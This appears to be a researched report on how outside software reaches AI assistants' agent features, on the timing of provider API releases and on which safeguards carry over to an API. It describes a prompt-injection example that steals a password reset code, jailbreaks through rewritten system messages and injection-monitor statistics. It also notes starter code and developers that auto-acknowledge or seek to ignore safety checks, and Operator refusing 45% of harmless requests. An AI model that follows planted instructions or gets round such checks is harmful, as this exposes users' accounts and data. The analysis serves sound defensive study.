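# Developer access to the autonomous task features of AI assistants

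## Autonomous task features and the ways a program can reach them

A hosted assistant is an AI chat product that a company runs on its own servers and people use through an app or website. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They began as tools for answering questions. They now also have autonomous task features, which let a user state a goal once and have the software carry out many steps towards it, sometimes for hours, without a new instruction for each.

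An application programming interface (API) lets a developer's software send requests to a service and get results back. Companies have long sold access to their models through APIs. Whether they should also let outside software start and steer the autonomous task features is a separate question, because they designed the chat products for a person who reads, approves and interrupts, and a program can call an API with no one present.

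### What the features do

Deep research is the simplest case, since the agent only reads and writes. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, a smaller model in ChatGPT first asks the user clarifying questions and rewrites the request as a detailed brief. The research model then searches the web, opens pages, looks for passages inside them and writes a report with citations, a process that can take tens of minutes.

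Other features can take actions as well as read information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets or web pages. It replaced an earlier agent mode, which had absorbed a browsing agent named Operator and which OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now lists as unavailable. ChatGPT Work can click buttons and fill in forms in a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the agent is designed to stop and ask a person for confirmation before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. Computer use lets an agent take such actions across the whole desktop.

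An agent that reads the open web can encounter prompt injection, which is text on a web page, in an email or in a file that the agent mistakes for an instruction and follows. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits their calendar and recent emails. The agent then reads a web page containing a planted comment, with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious site.

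Cloud coding agents work on software instead of web pages. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, copies a project's code onto a remote machine, runs commands there and proposes changes for people to review. Users can also save a prompt as a scheduled task that runs every night or whenever a colleague submits new code. ChatGPT has scheduled tasks too. On paid plans, they can run up to once an hour, and those triggered by events such as an incoming email can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

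### The loop underneath

A language model on its own only produces output from input, so it cannot open a page or save a file. It becomes an agent through the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop of model calls, tool use and memory. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" in much this sense for the core of Codex, the company's coding agent.

The harness first sends the model the task, a list of available tools, a record of what has happened so far, and a system message with standing instructions. The provider writes the system message in a chat product, and the developer writes it when using an API. The model replies with either a finished answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again.

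Anthropic's *Computer use tool* shows one turn of this loop in a task to find a picture of a cat. After receiving a screenshot of a desktop, the model returns a line of text about opening the web browser, followed by two tool requests, one for a left click at coordinates (512, 742) and one for a new screenshot. The model only describes these actions. The developer's application carries them out, sends back one result for each request and calls the model again.

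That program usually does its work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which an agent runs code or operates software. On long tasks, the record of past steps eventually outgrows what the model can take in, so the harness summarises it. Google's *Antigravity agent* documentation gives the threshold as about 135,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Harnesses can also split a job among several subagents and combine their findings. To the developer, all of this may look like one request. *How Gemini Managed Agents Works under the Hood* (Schmid, 2026) gives the example of a five-line program that returns a finished PDF with charts. To produce it, a sandbox starts up and the model repeats the loop until the task is done.

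### Five routes

Software can reach these abilities in five ways, which differ in who runs the harness, who runs the sandbox and who writes the system message.

| Route | Harness | Sandbox | System message |
|---|---|---|---|
| API to the model alone | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| API to one packaged ability | Developer for computer use, provider for deep research | Developer for computer use, provider for deep research | Developer |
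| Managed agent API | Provider | Provider, developer or a hosting partner | Developer |
| Call that triggers an agent in the user's own assistant | Provider | Usually the provider | Provider, with saved instructions from the user |
| Unofficial automation of the chat product | Provider | Provider | Provider |

With an API to the model alone, the developer gets model replies and builds everything else. OpenAI sells this as the Responses API and Anthropic as the Messages API. When OpenAI launched the Responses API, it reported customer complaints in *New tools for building agents* (2025) that a production-ready agent took extensive prompt iteration and custom orchestration. The company's Agents SDK, an open-source library, reduces this work by supplying the loop, but it runs inside the developer's own application. In its current comparison of the options, OpenAI rates the integration effort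 as high for the Responses API, medium for the SDK and low for a managed agent.

A packaged ability is narrower. In March 2025, OpenAI opened a computer-use tool to selected developers, with the model behind Operator, but developers had to translate its mouse and keyboard actions into commands on their own machines. OpenAI added safety checks against prompt injection, which are warnings that the API returns to the developer's software. The software must acknowledge a warning before the agent continues. With the deep-research models, OpenAI runs the searches and returns the report with a list of the calls that led to it. However, it leaves asking clarifying questions and rewriting the brief to the developer, and the model starts on whatever request it receives.

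#### Managed agent APIs

With a managed agent API, the provider runs the harness as well as the model for the developer. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a public beta of the company's version for all developers on 10 September 2026, with no fee beyond the tokens and tools that the agents use. The API uses the same harness as Codex. A developer sends a single request that names a model, some tools, an environment and a task. In OpenAI's sample request, the agent investigates why a web service has been returning errors for the past half hour, delegates parts of the analysis to up to three subagents and saves its findings with a recommended fix.

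OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation divides the service into four concepts. The agent is a configuration of model, instructions and tools. The environment is where it runs commands and keeps files. A session is a lasting instance of that agent at work, and events are the messages that pass in and out of the session. The developer's application creates a session, gives it a task and follows progress through a live stream or notices sent to the developer's server. The application can also redirect the agent mid-turn or give the same session another task later.

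Developers can choose where the sandbox runs, but they can't move the harness. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, an agent may have no environment, one that OpenAI hosts, or one on the developer's side, which can be just a laptop. In the last case, a small program on the developer's machine carries out the commands that the harness sends. Function tools also remain with the developer. The harness issues a call, the developer's code determines how to execute it, and the agent waits for the result. The harness code is public, so developers can inspect its logic.

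Organisations can rent a harness to avoid maintaining their own. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues that for most of them this maintenance is overhead that does nothing to set their product apart, and that a harness needs tuning to the behaviour of a particular model. One customer, Ciridae, credits the Agents API with raising its evaluation score from 0.71 to 0.85. OpenAI selected that testimonial for its announcement and does not describe the evaluation, so the testimonial helps explain the API's appeal but is weak evidence of how much it improves results.

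Anthropic and Google offer close counterparts. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a beta that is on by default for every API account and is built on the same four concepts. The developer again controls the system message, and the service can also start agents on a recurring schedule. Google's Antigravity agent, still in preview, gives the developer a Linux sandbox on Google's servers and the harness from Antigravity, the company's programming environment. Developers can add their own instructions, skills and data, as Google's *Building Managed Agents* describes. Google's first managed agent was Deep Research, according to its *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API*, so the distinction between a packaged ability and a managed agent can be slight. The standard OpenAI and Anthropic services keep session data, so they cannot be used with zero data retention, under which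 the provider does not store a customer's requests and outputs.

#### Triggering an agent that already exists

A program can also start an agent that somebody has set up in their own assistant. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes ChatGPT's workspace agents as saved workflows that a team can start from a chat, from Slack, on a schedule or through an API. The outside program sends a message but has little control over the run, because the agent's saved instructions, app permissions and approval settings govern it, according to OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026). OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* documents a call that returns a link to a ChatGPT conversation. The program can later check whether the run has finished or failed, but it cannot retrieve the agent's response through the API.

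Anthropic's equivalent starts a scheduled task (formerly called a "routine") in Claude Code. The credential described in *Trigger a routine through the API* works for only one task and gives no access to its results. A task accepts at most 30 starts an hour, and an account accepts at most 100 through the API. Text sent with the call reaches the model in a wrapper that labels it as untrusted data, and the agent should not act on it unless the user's saved prompt provides for that. However, the agent acts with the user's authority, and Anthropic notes that the agent's code changes and Slack messages appear under the user's name.

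Google has no exact equivalent. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists schedules for Gemini Spark, the task agent in the Gemini app, that respond to the time, incoming Gmail or news on a topic, but none that responds to an API call. The closest option is the API to Jules, a coding agent. Google's *Level Up Your Dev Game* has users create a key in their Jules settings and start work on the code repositories they have connected. But with Jules, the calling program writes the task, and Google approves the agent's plan automatically unless the program asks for a pause.

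#### Unofficial automation

The remaining route, which no provider offers, is to use the chat website through a script with an ordinary account. The script either controls a browser, typing into the message box and reading the reply off the page, or imitates the requests that the page sends. Everything the provider built around the model is still in place, including the confirmations, but a script that can read the page can also press the button that approves an action. A provider that objects has to detect such traffic and block it.

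### One task by two routes

A bakery owner might want to know each Monday which of four wholesalers has the best price for flour and boxes. She describes the comparison in ChatGPT and picks a time. On the first Monday, the agent opens the wholesalers' sites in its remote browser, by default asking her permission before it enters a new site. One wholesaler shows prices only to registered customers, so the agent pauses and OpenAI shows her a sign-in form that sends what she types directly to the remote browser without passing it to the model. She stays signed in for later weeks until the session expires. She gets a notification, reads the comparison and places the order herself. If she had also asked the agent to order, it should have stopped for her confirmation. According to OpenAI's help page on scheduled tasks, a task that needs approval waits until the user reviews it.

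Suppose a software firm builds the same comparison into a purchasing program that 300 bakeries use. The firm writes the agent's instructions and supplies two function tools, one to fetch a wholesaler's quotes and one to place an order. Every Monday its server creates a session for each bakery and sends the task. The harness calls the model, which requests the quotes, and the firm's code fetches and returns them. The agent then runs a short script in the sandbox to work out unit prices and saves a table. The service notifies the firm's server that the turn is over. The baker sees the table in the purchasing program and may never learn that OpenAI was involved.

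If the agent also places orders, the harness sends a call to the ordering tool, and the firm's code receives it. The firm may show the order to the baker and wait for approval, or place it immediately. ChatGPT asked the bakery's owner whether to place the order, but here the developer has decided in advance who makes that choice. OpenAI's customer is now the software firm, and the bakers are the firm's users. OpenAI can tell the bakers apart by a safety identifier, a code that a developer attaches to each end user's requests so that the provider can act against one user without affecting the others.

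### The case for withholding access

The bakery example is harmless, but the same changes apply when the task is a fraud or a break-in, and the argument for keeping such features in the chat product is based on them. A provider can also limit access without refusing it entirely. In a staged release, it opens a capability to one group, or through one interface, at a time, with a review between stages. Under trusted access, it gives verified people or organisations capabilities that other users do not get. The argument for withholding API access has to show that withholding is better than these options, as well as better than opening the API to everyone.

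The argument has six premises. Its claims about risk do not all have to be true, since any one of them would give a provider some reason to withhold API access to its autonomous agent. The argument also needs a claim about costs and a claim about substitutes, meaning other ways to get a comparable agent when a provider withholds that access.

1. API versions lose safeguards. The provider's system message, website permissions and confirmations belong to the chat product, and some of them disappear when a developer writes the instructions and builds the interface.
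2. API versions lose the person who watches. A user of the chat product can read along, refuse an approval or stop the task, whereas a program can run with nobody in that position.
3. API access allows misuse at greater volume. Software can start tasks by the thousand at any hour, so a criminal gains more from an API than from a chat window.
4. The provider sees less of what happens and can attribute less of it. The developer's application stands between the provider and the end user, and part of the work may take place on the developer's own machines.
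5. Misusers lack a comparable substitute. Someone who cannot reach the feature through an API will not find an agent of similar ability elsewhere at a similar cost.
6. The harm that withholding prevents outweighs the benefits that developers, and the people who would have used their products, lose.

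## Releasing a feature in the chat product first and to developers later

A provider that accepts some of these premises can still release a feature in its chat product first, watch what happens there, and give outside software access to it weeks or months later. OpenAI has staged releases by interface in this way since January 2025, and most of the dates and many of the reasons are on record.

### What a delay can buy

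One argument for giving developers access later is that testing before launch has limits. Operator, OpenAI's first browsing agent, acted on the live web, so the company told the outside testers who attacked it to avoid prompts that could do real damage. In some cases, the testers built mock websites or email accounts and attacked those instead. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), this testing may miss the worst cases, so the company began with a small group of users it could monitor closely.

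Delaying developer access also gives a company time to fix the flaws it finds. Operator had a monitor that watched the screen and paused the agent when it suspected a prompt injection. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of injections the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. The fix was quick because the attacks had already been found. Finding flaws takes longer, and early users do much of that work, mostly without meaning to.

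It is less clear how far these lessons apply to developers. By watching ChatGPT users, a provider can learn a good deal about ordinary mistakes and hostile web pages. It learns much less about what happens when a developer rewrites the system message or gives the agent access to a desktop full of company files, because Operator users could do neither. To find out how the API version behaves, the provider has to test it. If the delay served caution, there should be evidence besides the delay itself, such as tests of the API version or a safeguard that did not exist when the chat product launched.

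### Operator and deep research

The API dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's running list of changes for developers.

| Capability | First release in OpenAI's own product | Release in the API | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's computer-use model | 23 January 2025, to a limited group | 11 March 2025, to selected developers | 47 days |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 142 days |
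| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | September 2026 | None announced |

Operator is the best documented of these cases. On the day the API preview opened, OpenAI added a section to the system card explaining why it had gone slowly, including that developers could change the system message and that criminals could work at greater volume. Before the preview, the company had testers look for risks that the API added. They tried to talk the model out of its refusals, looked for harmful mistakes outside the browser, and checked whether the model skipped confirmations. OpenAI concluded that the existing safeguards helped but did not rule out mistakes or misuse by developers. It gave no figures for these tests, so readers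 can't tell how much worse the API version was.

In those 47 days, OpenAI carried over two of Operator's warnings, one for suspected prompt injections and one for sensitive websites. It also supplied a ready-made container in which developers could run the agent isolated from the rest of their machines, and extended its monitoring to suspicious patterns of API use.

Even then, OpenAI gave access only to selected developers in usage tiers 3 to 5. Developers move up the tiers by spending money, so a high tier shows that they pay their bills but little else about them. OpenAI didn't build computer use into a general-purpose API model until almost a year later, with GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. The slow release suggests caution, possibly as much about quality as about crime. The earlier model scored only 38.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, and OpenAI described it as not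 yet highly reliable at such tasks.

Deep research took three times as long to reach developers, with much less explanation. OpenAI launched it for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan and extended it to the $20 Plus plan on 25 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company used the time between these releases for further human probing and automated testing of selected risks. It rated the model medium risk in all four categories it then tracked, the highest rating at which its rules allowed deployment. Developers waited another four months, which none of this explains.

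TechCrunch reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was keeping the model out of its API while it worked out how to assess the risk of AI persuading people to change their beliefs. OpenAI then corrected this, saying that its persuasion work and its API plans were separate, but the correction leaves open why it withheld the model. The persuasion section of the system card now draws no link to the API. It says that OpenAI is revising its approach to persuasion risk, and that a slow model with low usage limits would be poorly suited to mass persuasion campaigns.

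In *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, OpenAI told developers that they could now start deep research from their own internal tools, and listed the prices. The changelog entry mentions no new safeguard.

Limited computing capacity is a better explanation for this case. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that when deep research reached Plus subscribers in February 2025, they got 10 queries a month, while Pro subscribers got 120. The limit of 10 for paying customers probably reflects a shortage of capacity. In late April, users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Does OpenAI API support the Deep Research model?*, noticed a lighter version that ran on a smaller model, o4-mini, and gave Plus subscribers 15 more tasks a month. Two months later, OpenAI released both versions in the API, with input tokens for the lighter one at a fifth of the price.

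Another obstacle was that deep research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release to developers until 16 April. Opening deep research to developers in February would have meant selling access to an unfinished model. This explains about half the delay, but developers waited almost ten more weeks after o3 came out.

In July 2025, OpenAI combined the two features in an agent that could research, use a remote browser and run commands in a terminal, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The changelog lists no API release under that agent's name. Developers could buy the components and assemble something similar, but the changelog shows no managed agent with an OpenAI-hosted browser until 29 September 2026, more than fourteen months later, when the company added computer use to the Agents API. The table omits the 2025 agent because OpenAI never released it to developers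 as a distinct product, and this omission makes the record look more consistent than it was. Models have usually reached developers within weeks, while a complete managed agent has taken much longer.

The Agents API itself was released in stages. It launched on 10 September 2026, added a hosted browser on 29 September, and let developers schedule recurring tasks from 23 October. The changelog gives no reasons for this order, which could reflect either caution or simply when each feature was finished.

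### The Codex models and GPT-5.5

By late 2025, OpenAI's stated concern had shifted from browsing mistakes to computer crime. Its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex had stronger cybersecurity abilities than any model the company had released before. *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) announced that paying ChatGPT users could use it in Codex immediately, and promised API access in the coming weeks, once OpenAI could enable it safely. OpenAI had not rated the model "High" for cyber capability, but was planning as though each new model might reach that level. It also promised to use lessons from the first release to guide later access.

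OpenAI illustrated the stakes with the case of Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer who had used the previous Codex model to study a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Within a week he had found other, previously unknown flaws, which he reported to React's maintainers, whereas a criminal would have kept them secret. But MacPherson worked in the command-line version of Codex, one of the products in which GPT-5.2-Codex was available from the first day, and one program can easily start another from the command line. Withholding the API therefore prevents less automation for a coding agent of this kind than for a feature on a web page.

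OpenAI opened API access after 27 days. The changelog entry describes the model as suited to agentic coding tasks. It lists no safeguards added since December and no lessons from Codex users, though OpenAI may have learned some in the meantime.

GPT-5.3-Codex followed the same path a little faster. It began to roll out in Codex on 5 February 2026, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex for software tasks on paid plans*, and reached the API on 24 February. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The blogger codys9arage reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex Released* that OpenAI said at launch it was still working on enabling API access safely. This account is second-hand, but it matches what OpenAI had written about the previous model.

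The shortest delay was one day. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) announced the model for paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, and said it was not yet in the API because "API deployments require different safeguards". OpenAI said it was working with partners and customers on the safety and security requirements for serving the model at scale. The next day it added a note at the top of the page saying that GPT-5.5 was now in the API and that the system card had been updated to describe the extra safeguards.

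OpenAI delayed API access by one day, citing safety. In its favour, the updated system card ties API access to particular safeguards, which the changelog entries for the Codex models do not. But one day is too short to learn much about real use. The safeguards must have been finished, or nearly so, when OpenAI wrote that it still needed them, and the launch post already listed the API prices. The remaining step on 23 April may have been a last check, an agreement with a customer, or a matter of scheduling. The published reason is consistent with any of these.

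The launch post also indicates that ChatGPT came ahead of the API only for the general public. Nearly 200 trusted partners had tried GPT-5.5 before release. The head of Axiom Bio, a drug-discovery company, described running the model in the company's own harness, so outside software was apparently controlling GPT-5.5 before ordinary ChatGPT subscribers had access to it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for everyone. The model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the company held back parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set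 of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that could stop the agent if it appeared to exceed its authority.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations in Daybreak Access, a trusted-access programme, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paid ChatGPT plans and the API were to follow together over the next few days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services in the same stage as ChatGPT and the API. The changelog dates the API release to 3 September, so it is uncertain when ordinary developers could first send requests, but OpenAI announced no plan to release the model in ChatGPT before the API.

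If OpenAI's new monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops. This is a good solution when no one is there to review the action, though it disrupts developers whose legitimate work triggers the monitoring. It also shows that a provider can release a feature in the API from the first day under a stricter rule, instead of making developers wait.

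OpenAI restricted access to the most sensitive abilities according to who users were and what they intended to do, regardless of which interface they used. Advanced cybersecurity abilities went first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, appeared in the changelog on 30 October for approved organisations only.

### Developers first

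Anthropic released computer use to developers first, offering it through its API as a public beta in October 2024, three months before Operator, with no equivalent in its own chat product. It called the ability experimental and error-prone, and wanted developers' feedback early. It also argued that computer use would be more dangerous in a more capable model, so it was better to introduce it while models were still fairly weak and work through the problems before they became more capable. Anthropic began piloting its own browser agent, a Chrome extension, with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025.

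Developers can be a safer group to start with than chat users. There are fewer of them, they are more used to software that breaks, and they can put an experimental agent in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it. A chat subscriber may well try a browser agent in a browser that is signed in to a bank. But a public beta lets in almost anyone, and a developer can use the agent against strangers. Which group is safer to admit first depends on whether the provider worries more about harm to its users or harm by them. OpenAI worried about both and still began with the chat product, so the choice also involves judgement and business interests. At that time, Anthropic earned most of its revenue from API customers and OpenAI earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT, and each released first to its main customers.

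Google's order was closer to OpenAI's. It released deep research as a consumer product in December 2024, two months before OpenAI did (Platformer, *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*). It offered the agent to developers a year later, so they waited more than twice as long for it as for OpenAI's. For computer use, Google opened its Project Mariner browser agent to subscribers in May 2025 and put a computer-use model in its API that October.

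### Caution, capacity or a head start

A provider could delay developer access out of caution, because it is short of computing power, or to give its own product a head start. It may have all three reasons and mention only the one that reflects best on it, but each reason leads to different predictions.

OpenAI's models with higher risk ratings reached developers sooner, which suggests that caution did not set the length of the wait. GPT-5.2-Codex, which fell short of the High rating, took 27 days to reach the API. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, both rated High, took 19 days and one day, respectively. Astra, rated Critical, had no separate delay for developers. The wait was also shorter for a more capable model. The model that scored 38.1% on OSWorld took 47 days to reach selected developers, much longer than GPT-5.5, which scored 78.7% on a revised version of the test.

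OpenAI can fairly reply that it reuses and improves its safeguards from one launch to the next. *Path to Astra* describes cyber protections that grew stronger with each release since February. On this account, the early delays made the later, faster releases possible, and the general delay before Astra shows that the company will still wait when it thinks the risks exceed its safeguards. However, a company that had noticed its developers leaving for rivals would have followed much the same sequence.

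Limited computing capacity explains the delay for deep research best and the delay for GPT-5.5 worst, because the GPT-5.5 delay was too short for a company to build a data centre. A provider that is short of capacity also does not have to shut developers out, because it can ration API use through prices and rate limits. Habit is another possible explanation. In August 2026 OpenAI gave Ultrafast mode, which makes a model answer sooner, to selected customers, and from late September it offered the mode on newer models to API customers generally. OpenAI therefore stages the release of even those features that raise no particular safety concern, so a limited preview is not in itself evidence of such a concern.

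The evidence that companies delay developer access to give their own products a head start is only circumstantial. OpenAI's subscribers could use the Codex models in its own coding agent nearly four weeks before firms that build competing tools on the API could, which is a useful lead in that business. GPT-5.5 fits this explanation less well. Developers waited only one day for it, too short a lead to matter, and OpenAI's announcement already included praise for the model from the chief executive of Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool.

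The record shows which precautions were documented and which were only promised. For Operator, OpenAI published a reason for the delay, an account of its tests and a list of new safeguards. For GPT-5.5 it published a reason and then the safeguards, and for the Codex models little more than the reason. For the deep research API, no stated reason remains after the correction. The record doesn't show how much each motive mattered, because a company that holds back an API for safety may also welcome the head start.

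A provider that justifies a delay by saying its safeguards are unfinished, whatever its motive, commits itself to giving developers access once they are finished. Unfinished safeguards don't justify keeping developers out indefinitely unless the provider can name the missing safeguard and explain why nobody can build it.

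## Which safeguards carry over to an API

The argument for withholding access starts from the claim that an agent loses safeguards when developers reach it through an API. Operator is a good test of this claim because OpenAI sorted its safeguards into four layers in the system card and then described what changed when developers got the model. The figures are now historical because OpenAI shut down the API version of that model on 23 July 2026, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*. The division of work between provider and developer has changed much less.

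| Layer | In Operator, January 2025 | In the API, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Refusal of harmful tasks, resistance to prompt injection | Carries over, but the developer writes the system message |
| System-level checks | A monitor that paused the agent, a block on certain websites | Changes hands in part: OpenAI detects a suspected injection, and the developer's software responds |
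| Product design | A remote browser, and a screen where the user watched and confirmed actions | Disappears unless the developer builds it again |
| Policy enforcement | Monitoring for abuse, action against users | Carries over, with the developer as the customer |

OpenAI designed these layers to address three sources of risk: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, and a website that attacks the agent. An API adds a fourth, the developer, who may be careless or hostile and who controls some of the protections against the other three.

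### The trained model

Safeguards trained into the model carry over best, because the developer calls the same model. In OpenAI's internal test of harmful tasks, such as buying illicit goods, Operator refused 97% of the tasks. The test included requests that came up partway through a conversation. OpenAI had tuned Operator to be especially cautious, which made it somewhat less useful to ordinary users. It refused 45% of the harmless requests in a standard test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on.

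Developers can't remove this training through the API, but they can write instructions that work against it. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2025 that an editable system message made it easier to jailbreak the model, meaning to trick it into doing things it would otherwise refuse. The 97% therefore describes the model under OpenAI's own instructions, and the system card has no equivalent figure for instructions from a hostile developer. The card for the agent that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in July 2025 has no such figure either. That agent took no developer-written messages at launch, so OpenAI tested only what happened when the user's message conflicted with its own system message.

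Newer models don't always refuse more reliably. The July 2025 agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, down from 98% for the version of Operator that ran on o3.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible to 62% of them with no mitigation, 47% with protective prompting alone, and 23% in its final version. Because OpenAI chose scenarios that had already worked, these are not rates for everyday browsing. OpenAI staff reviewed the results by hand and found only one remaining case truly concerning.

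A developer could most easily lose the improvement from 62% to 47%, because it came from wording that OpenAI gave the model, and a developer who writes a new system message may leave such wording out. OpenAI published no score for the trained model without the protective prompt, although many developers probably used the model that way.

The July 2025 results come closer to showing what training does alone, because OpenAI tested the model without its monitors and other defences. In the agent's visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant planted instructions in 95% of red-teaming cases. It resisted only 67% of attacks designed to make it fetch private data and send it away, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. A developer who relied on training alone would have had an agent that failed to resist about a third of these more serious attacks in this test.

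### The four risks OpenAI named

When it opened the computer-use model to selected developers in March 2025, OpenAI named four risks that the API added.

1. The model might make mistakes outside the browser, where it had less experience. OpenAI recommended human oversight there.
2. Developers could change the system message, which made jailbreaks more likely.
3. Prompt injection could do more damage, because a developer might run the agent directly on a computer's operating system. The agent would also meet hostile text in more places than web pages.
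4. Criminals could automate spam or fraud at greater volume.

OpenAI's added measures cover these risks unevenly. The safety checks carried over from Operator address prompt injection and sensitive websites. The ready-made container limits the damage from mistakes and injections if the developer uses it. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's existing refusals and more monitoring to address rewritten system messages and large-scale abuse. Monitoring can catch a hostile developer, but it does not restore OpenAI's own instructions to the model.

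Microsoft offered the same preview model on stricter terms. According to its *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)*, developers had to register, and only those who met Microsoft's criteria got access. Microsoft also told them to run the tool on virtual machines with no access to sensitive data. Registration lets a provider control who gets the model, but the provider still relies on developers to isolate the machine.

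### How a safety check works

The monitor that paused Operator at a suspected injection was separate from the model. In testing sessions, it caught 76 of 77 injection attempts, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. The attempt it missed had not fooled Operator. The monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use.

In the API, OpenAI still runs the detection, but the developer is responsible for the pause. The model's request for an action, such as a click, comes with a list of pending safety checks. OpenAI's *Input Items* specifies that each check has an identifier, a code for the type of warning and a message. To continue, the developer's software must send back the acknowledged checks with the next screenshot. The API rejects a screenshot sent without them.

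A developer automating a Windows computer ran into this and asked for help on OpenAI's forum, in *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*. The first error appeared when the agent tried to click on certain icons. A later warning included the code for malicious instructions and a message that the application might perform "malicious or unauthorized actions". The developer wanted to know how to make the agent ignore the error and continue. The warning may well have been false, but the developer was treating it as a fault in the program.

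The exchange doesn't show whether a person has read the warning. Steel, a company that rents out cloud browsers, publishes starter code that acknowledges every check automatically. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* advises developers to change one setting in production so that a person must approve each check. If a developer leaves the setting alone, the monitor still detects attacks but doesn't stop them, and the agent's only remaining protection is the model's own resistance.

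The current sample code in OpenAI's computer use guide is safer because it stops when a safety check is pending. OpenAI tells developers to add a way of approving checks only once their application can handle them. However, this protection covers only one of the two ways to operate a computer through the API. With the computer tool, the model returns individual clicks and keystrokes, sometimes with safety checks attached. With code execution, the model writes a script that operates the screen, and the developer's software runs it. OpenAI recommends code execution for GPT-6 Astra, and its instructions for that method mention no safety checks.

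OpenAI can still intervene on its own servers, as it does when its monitoring stops an Astra task in the API. The sample code treats any response that does not finish normally as an error and ends the run. But a developer who follows the current recommendation may never receive the kind of warning OpenAI carried over from Operator in 2025.

### What false alarms do to an unattended agent

A false-alarm rate of 46 in 13,704 sounds negligible, at about a third of one percent. Over a long task it adds up. If each screen has the same chance of a false alarm, and screens are independent, the sum for a harmless task of 100 screens is:

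- Chance of a false alarm on one screen: 46 / 13,704 ≈ 0.00336
- Chance of no false alarm on 100 screens: (1 − 0.00336)^100 ≈ 0.71
- Chance of at least one: 1 − 0.71 ≈ 0.29

So about 29% of such tasks would pause unnecessarily at least once. The chance is lower for shorter tasks. Steel says a simple browsing task takes 15 to 40 turns, which would make the chance between 5% and 13% at one screen per turn.

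Suppose the software firm that serves 300 bakeries had its agent read the wholesalers' websites through computer use, at 40 screens per bakery. Every Monday, about 38 of the 300 runs would stop on a false alarm. In ChatGPT, each baker would see a warning, look at the page and continue, but the firm has to decide in advance what its software will do when a run stops.

If the software acknowledges every warning, all 300 runs finish, including any that a hostile page has taken over. If it abandons every run with a warning, 38 bakers get no price comparison and complain to the firm's support staff. The firm could also send the warnings to an employee, who would have around 40 to read each week. That is manageable, but with 30,000 bakeries it would be a full-time job or more. As a compromise, the software could sort the warnings by code, approving those about sensitive sites that the firm has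 already vetted and refusing any about malicious instructions.

Most warnings would be false even though the monitor is accurate. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each injection it caught. The 90% precision comes from a test set with many attacks, and precision falls as attacks become rarer. An employee who has dismissed 34 harmless warnings may dismiss the next one too, and a programmer will be tempted to automate the dismissals.

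False alarms probably cluster, contrary to the assumption of independence, because screens within a task resemble each other. At the same average rate, clustered alarms would stop fewer tasks but would stop those tasks repeatedly. A single odd page on one wholesaler's site could also stop the runs of every bakery that buys there. The rate is for a monitor from January 2025, and current monitors may do better or worse.

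### What the developer has to rebuild

Product-design safeguards change the most, because the developer supplies the screen, the browser and the machine. When OpenAI introduced the computer-use tool, Willison noted that developers would apparently have to run the sandbox themselves, and called this the difficult part.

OpenAI now advises developers to provide many of the safeguards that its chat product used to handle for them. It recommends running the agent in an isolated browser or virtual machine, blocking any site or action not on an approved list, and asking the user before consequential actions. OpenAI also warns that "the model's request to act is not user permission", so the developer's program has to enforce these rules before it carries out an action, with written instructions to the model serving only as support.

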